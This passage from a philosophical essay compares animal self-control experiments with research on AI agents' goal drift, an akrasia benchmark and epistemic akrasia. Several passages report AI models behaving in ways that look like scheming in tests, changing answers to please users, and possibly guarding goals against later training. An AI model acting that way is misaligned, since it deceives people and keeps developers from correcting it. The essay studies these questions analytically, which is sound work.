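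Ainslie's curve would explain the capuchins' behaviour, since food within reach is worth far more to them than it was when they chose. Alternatively, a capuchin that picks the larger, later reward may just be reaching for the bigger pile, not choosing to wait. In another test, an animal gets whichever of two amounts it didn't reach for, so it has to reach for the smaller amount to get the larger. *Retesting reverse-reward performance in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella) after 16 years* (2026) notes that chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and capuchins all find this difficult.

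Even a real choice to wait isn't a resolution unless the animal expects to be tempted. There is some evidence that scrub-jays prepare for desires they don't yet have. *Time in mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight jays learned that one room had breakfast and another didn't. One evening, after the jays had eaten their fill, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them food they could store. The jays hid about 16.3 items on average in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. They seem to have been preparing to satisfy a later hunger, whereas the smoker prepares to resist her craving.

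An experiment with pigeons that Ainslie published in 1974 comes nearer. The pigeons got a little food immediately if they pecked a key, and more food later if they didn't. Most of them nearly always pecked it. But three of the ten learned to peck a different key beforehand, which prevented the tempting one from becoming available, and they didn't peck the earlier key when it didn't have this effect.

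This is diachronic self-control, but the pigeons needn't have foreseen their own weakness. When the early key was available, both rewards were some way off, and on Ainslie's theory the pigeons then preferred the larger one. They only had to learn that pecking this key led to more food. The experiment also can't show whether a pigeon would have kept a resolution, because pecking the key removed the temptation.

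### Willpower and self-supplied motivation

Holton defines willpower as what people use to keep their resolutions, so an animal that makes no resolutions can't use it. Henden's definition is broader, requiring only a mental effort against one's own inclinations. A chimpanzee that looks for a magazine to avoid grabbing the sweets could meet it, although nobody knows whether this takes the chimpanzee any effort.

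There is better evidence that animals have some of the parts from which Sripada thinks people build self-control. Macaques and dogs can learn to respond to one signal and hold back at another. Loyant and colleagues describe a study that scanned the brains of conscious dogs and found frontal regions involved in holding back. They also describe experiments in which damage to the prefrontal cortex made marmosets worse at reaching round a barrier. So these animals can stop themselves from acting, partly using the same general area of the brain as people. This doesn't show that they use the ability to support a judgement or a decision, as Sue does when she refuses a cigarette.

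Animals supply their own motivation in the sense that they can act without outside reward. The chimpanzees played with toys even when they had no sweets to resist and nobody rewarded them for playing. But supplying motivation could also mean endorsing a desire, which Frankfurt's wantons can't do, or creating motivation by an act of will. None of these experiments shows an animal doing either. The chimpanzees already wanted more sweets, and the toys probably made the sweets in front of them easier to ignore.

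A Humean would say that the chimpanzee waits because its desire for more sweets is stronger than its desire for the ones it can reach, and that the same kind of explanation is enough for a smoker who refuses a cigarette.

### Holding to a plan without judging it best

Some animals may have a simpler kind of strong will. Koi's definition of self-control requires no judgement about which option is best, and Henden allows that young children can have strong wills without being guided by such judgements. If that is right, it seems arbitrary to deny that any animal has a strong will just because animals don't deliberate as adult humans do.

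Some animals behave as if they had plans. Wolves stalking prey wait until they are close enough before they pounce. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (2019) describes a female chimpanzee who knew where some food was and learned not to go to it when a dominant male might take it from her. On the view that having a will comes in degrees, a worm that leaves a patch of food has nothing like a will, a chimpanzee that distracts itself has something like one, and a person who makes and keeps resolutions has one in the full sense.

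The reply is that these animals persist without exercising will. Holton's early-morning runner can persist on habit alone, and a wolf can persist because, at every moment of the hunt, it wants to catch the deer more than it wants to pounce too soon. Nothing in its behaviour shows that it has settled on a plan and is keeping to it. The same is true of the chimpanzee with the magazine, which may prefer the larger pile throughout. If so, it is patient, and clever about staying patient, but it isn't keeping to an earlier decision.

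This reply is strong against the examples so far, but experimenters could test it. They could let some chimpanzees choose the larger, later reward and put others, equally fond of sweets, in the same situation without a choice. If those that had chosen held out longer when a better temptation appeared, their choice would seem to be helping them wait, beyond the effect of their present desires. That would be some evidence of an intention, but not of a resolution unless the chimpanzees had chosen partly because they expected to be tempted.

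## Whether artificial agents can be strong-willed or weak-willed

Researchers can tell an AI agent what its goal is, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. Such an agent is usually a language model, a program that has learned to predict text, with tools that let it act over many steps without a person approving each one. Its instructions are in writing, and researchers can run it again with a single sentence changed. They can therefore find out fairly easily whether an agent keeps to its goal, but it is much harder to find out whether doing so involves anything like a will.

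### How long agents keep to a task

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35% by October. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be before an agent fails half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

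These hours are the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they measure how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. They are a poor measure of persistence, because an agent that fails an eight-hour task may have kept working at it throughout and written bad code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes other failures, in which models finished the task but showed poor judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

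### Goal drift under pressure

To measure persistence, researchers have to give an agent a reason to abandon its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 quarters, it received complaints from investors, news of successful rivals and other messages favouring a competing goal, such as profit. None of the messages told it to change its goal.

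Arike and colleagues measured *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its goal, by comparing each model's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If a model cut the share of its budget going to suitable stocks from 80% to 60%, its drift score was 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models pursuing profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models pursuing low emissions. The models drifted less when the instructions called the assigned goal their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore the other goal. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

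In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models or model versions, all from 2025. With profit as the goal, none of the seven drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the original four models, still drifted.

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and had them take over the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

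In a harder version, the models were told to reduce emissions for 32 quarters and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for those 32 quarters and the next ten, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others mostly put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones the fund already held.

### Whether drift is weakness of will

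A model that ignores its investors' complaints may have resisted them, or they may never have tempted it. A drift score of zero is consistent with either explanation, as is a chimpanzee's patience. One way to tell would be to check whether the complaints raise the model's probability of buying the wrong stocks, even when it buys the right ones.

Inherited drift isn't obviously a case of giving in to temptation either. The model is a little like Ainslie's smoker, who takes last night's cigarette as evidence of what she will do tonight. But she gives in because refusing now seems less worthwhile, whereas the model may just be continuing the pattern in front of it. Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the record got longer. The model may also have misunderstood its instructions. If a fund has bought green stocks for years without objection,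 it may have concluded that the owners want them. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when it was explicitly told that it had to use the whole budget, including the money in stocks it already held.

An agent can also lose its goal by forgetting it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that an agent that compresses its earlier record to save space can silently erase part of it. An agent that loses its instructions this way is not weak-willed, just as a smoker who loses all memory of having quit is not weak-willed for smoking again.

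Weakness of will also requires that giving up the resolution be unreasonable, which drift scores don't measure. In Menon and colleagues' second setting, agents ordered an emergency room queue and were told to put insured patients first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agents to prioritize by medical need. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. This counts as resisting drift, but a nurse who dropped such a policy after watching uninsured patients die would not be weak-willed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence.

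*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) comes closer to testing what an intention does. Arjmandi built an agent that plays puzzle games and keeps its plan in a store outside the language model, where ordinary code reads it. With the store, the agent never abandoned its plan in the steps that Arjmandi could score, giving it an abandonment score of 0.00. Without the store, the score rose to 1.00.

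This is weaker evidence than it seems that a stored intention keeps an agent on course, because the agent without a store had never adopted the plan it "abandoned". Arjmandi's software worked out in the background what the full system would have planned, and scored the agent against that. There was also only one game, with two usable runs without the store, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. Even when the store worked, the language model may have been held to its plan by something outside it, as Odysseus was by his ropes.

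### The Akrasia Benchmark

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, applies the idea of akrasia to language models directly. Yang's Akrasia Benchmark has 132 questions about simple facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. It asks each question in four ways:

- plainly, to see whether the model knows the answer;
- in different words;
- after about 250 tokens of filler;
- with a "temptation", such as a remark that many people say the capital of France is London, a wrong multiple-choice option, or the question "It's not Paris, is it?"

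Yang counted how many initially correct answers stayed correct. The ranges cover four methods of generating the model's answers.

| Model | Different words | After filler | Under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 |

Temptation therefore had an effect that rewording and distraction don't explain, but the effect was small for every model except Llama. Yang says the benchmark is too easy and the method too simple. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Larger models were better than smaller ones at resisting claims about what many people say, but slightly worse on questions like "It's not Paris, is it?"

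It is doubtful that changing a factual answer under pressure is akrasia. If the model says "London" because the remark persuaded it, it has changed its mind, and its answer fits what it now believes. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) makes this point about models that drop an answer when a user objects. If the model still believes that the answer is Paris and says "London" to please the user, it might be akratic, but only if it also judges that it would be better to tell the truth. The benchmark doesn't distinguish these cases. The model also hasn't resolved to keep saying "Paris", so it isn't giving up a resolution when it changes its answer.

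Yang also asked 11 models whether *scheming*, or secretly pursuing one's own ends, is the best course, all things considered. All of them rejected it, although many of the same models had behaved in ways that looked like scheming in other researchers' tests. This mismatch is closer to akrasia because it concerns action. But OpenAI's o3 said only that scheming is "rarely" the best course, and several others allowed exceptions, so a model that schemes in a test may take its situation to be one of them.

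Another possibility is that the model has the knowledge to act better but doesn't use it. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes being able to explain an action's consequences from giving that knowledge weight when acting. Aristotle drew much the same distinction to explain how a man overcome by appetite can still recite the right words.

### Believing what one judges unjustified

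Agolli discusses *epistemic akrasia*, which is believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. Suppose an agent examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator doesn't point to any mistake, but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the flaw is there.

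Agolli argues that keeping a conclusion despite a warning from the agent's own self-assessment can be a sign of competence, because the process that decides which conclusions to keep may have information that the self-assessment lacks. In Agolli's invented example, an agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a good one earns a point, keeping a bad one loses a point, and dropping either scores nothing. An agent that drops them all scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800.

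Now suppose that an internal signal is present for 95% of the good conclusions and 5% of the bad ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 good ones and 45 bad ones, and scores 50. Its self-assessment can't detect this signal and relies on a weaker clue. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but it rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps, including 57 good ones. If the agent dropped all 101, its score would fall to 37. It does better to keep them and check them before reporting them.

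The arithmetic is right, but Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown such a signal in any current system. The argument also concerns belief, whereas strength and weakness of will concern action. The agent hasn't resolved to believe in the flaw, and no desire tempts it to. If it thinks it best to check the conclusion before reporting it, and does so, it acts on its better judgement even while epistemically akratic.

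The case is more like that of Arpaly's Emily, who responds to good reasons for leaving chemistry even though she wrongly discounts them. If an agent's judgements about what to do were similarly ill-informed, training it to always follow them could make it act worse.

### Plans on top of reflexes

Scott Alexander's essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests how an AI system might come to have a weak will in the ordinary sense. Training could first give the system quick reflexes that work well enough, and a planner might later develop on top of them. The planner would at first be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely mainly on the reflexes. As the planner improved, the system should come to favour it, but if training stopped before this change was complete, the system could plan one thing and do another.

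Alexander thinks human willpower may work this way too, with a planning part of the mind competing with instincts. This resembles Sripada's divided mind, but it is closer to Haas's account because which part wins depends largely on how well each has done before. This also means a system could be weak-willed for a time and become single-minded with more training.

Menon and colleagues' results offer slight support. In one experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version that reasons before acting usually switched. Reasoning may have helped a plan override a habit, but the reasoning version may simply have been more likely to notice the new instructions. It also did no better than the standard version in the tests where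 the goal changed partway through.

To test this properly, researchers would have to find the reflex and the plan inside the model. They can strengthen or weaken some of a model's internal representations directly. If strengthening the reflex changed what the model did but left its plan intact, and strengthening the plan reversed the effect, the two would seem to be competing. Alexander's conjecture also predicts that such conflicts are most common soon after planning appears in training and become rarer later. Researchers could check this by testing copies of the model saved at different stages.

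### Whether a given goal can be the agent's own

One objection is that an AI agent can't be strong-willed because it has no goals of its own to hold to. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) takes an argument of this kind from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who distinguished *original* from *derivative* purposes. A computer's purposes are derivative. It is calculating a payroll only because people designed it or use it for that, and if somebody ran the same program to calculate pi, it would be calculating pi instead. People and animals have original purposes because things matter to them regardless of how others use them.

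Dai thinks the argument applies to modern AI too, because a machine can become more capable without acquiring a purpose of its own. Developers can train a model to follow principles describing how a good model would behave, but people wrote those principles.

If machines couldn't be strong-willed or weak-willed because their goals have outside causes, people couldn't be either. Sue's wish to be healthy presumably came from evolution, her parents and her doctor. List (2025) similarly argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped their character and preferences.

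This answers the point about who wrote the principles, but what Taylor's computer is doing also depends on its users while it runs. That seems less true of an agent managing a fund. If the agent looks up an oil company's emissions and then sells the shares, its goal of reducing emissions explains the sale even when the people who set it up are absent. They couldn't make the sale a different action, such as calculating pi, just by wanting it to be one. The trading experiments don't answer the harder question of whether anything *matters* to the agent.

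List proposes that a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. We have good reason to think a system meets these conditions if treating it as making choices explains its behaviour clearly better than any simpler account. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because a mechanical description is enough to explain its behaviour.

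List argues that a system can have alternatives even if its code is deterministic, because we explain choices in terms of goals and beliefs, and at that level of description more than one action may be open to it. Many systems act only when someone prompts them, but they can still be agents, just as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it is awake.

On this view, the trading agents probably make choices, at least in a modest sense. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal from profit to low emissions, the GPT and Gemini models changed their investments immediately, so their investments seem to have depended on the goal. But they gave up profit so readily that it is hard to believe they cared about it in Frankfurt's sense, which involves wanting to keep wanting it. If these models had a lasting goal of their own, it was more likely following instructions than making a profit. The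 models that kept pursuing profit weren't necessarily more strong-willed, because they may not have noticed that the goal had changed.

### Guarding a goal

The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also mentions evidence that models sometimes consider how their present behaviour will affect later versions of the model, which they sometimes call their future selves. If a model did this to protect a goal, that would be some evidence that it cares about the goal in Frankfurt's sense.

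Guarding a goal isn't necessarily strength of will, though. A woman who refuses a drug that would make her stop loving her children is protecting what she cares about, but she may not be tempted to take it. Strength of will requires a desire that conflicts with a resolution, whereas training is something developers do to a model. If the model expects to want something different after training, protecting its present goal is closer to diachronic self-control.

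Holding to a goal can also be obstinate if the goal is bad or the developers have good reason to change it. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that never drift from their goals may be harder to correct. An agent that holds to its goal against an investor's complaints but gives it up when its developers find a mistake in the goal would be more reasonable than one that resists both.

### Which accounts current agents satisfy

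Current agents can persist in the Humean sense if we count whatever states favour one action over another as desires. In one respect, the Humean account may work better for them than for people. Holton objects that Humeans infer the strength of a desire from the action it is supposed to explain. With some models, researchers can see how probable each option is before the model acts, and so predict how much pressure would change its choice.

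Agents may also meet Koi's definition of self-control, which requires only that they keep to an intention despite a competing motive. This depends on whether the investors' complaints gave the agents such a motive.

It is unclear whether any current agent is akratic. The best candidates are the models that identified the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks. This would be akrasia only if they judged, when they kept the stocks, that selling would be better. They may instead have failed to realise that the goal required selling. Like Alexander's conjecture, the accounts that divide the mind are undecided because they depend on what is happening inside the model.

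Holton's account is harder to satisfy. The instruction to ignore emissions completely is partly like a resolution, because it specifies in advance what the agent will have to withstand. But the researchers foresaw the temptation and made the decision, so the agent would at least have to adopt the decision as its own. An experimenter could instead warn an agent about the complaints, let it decide how to respond to them, and see whether it held out longer than an agent that received the same warning but made no decision.

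Even if it did, that wouldn't show that it had used willpower. Models that reason at length before acting do more computation, which sometimes helps them keep to a goal. But a chess program also does more computation in a difficult position, and nobody thinks it is resisting an urge to play a worse move.

In these experiments, agents showed no sign of creating motivation by an act of will. Arike and colleagues did reliably make agents hold to their goals more firmly, but they did so by writing stronger instructions.
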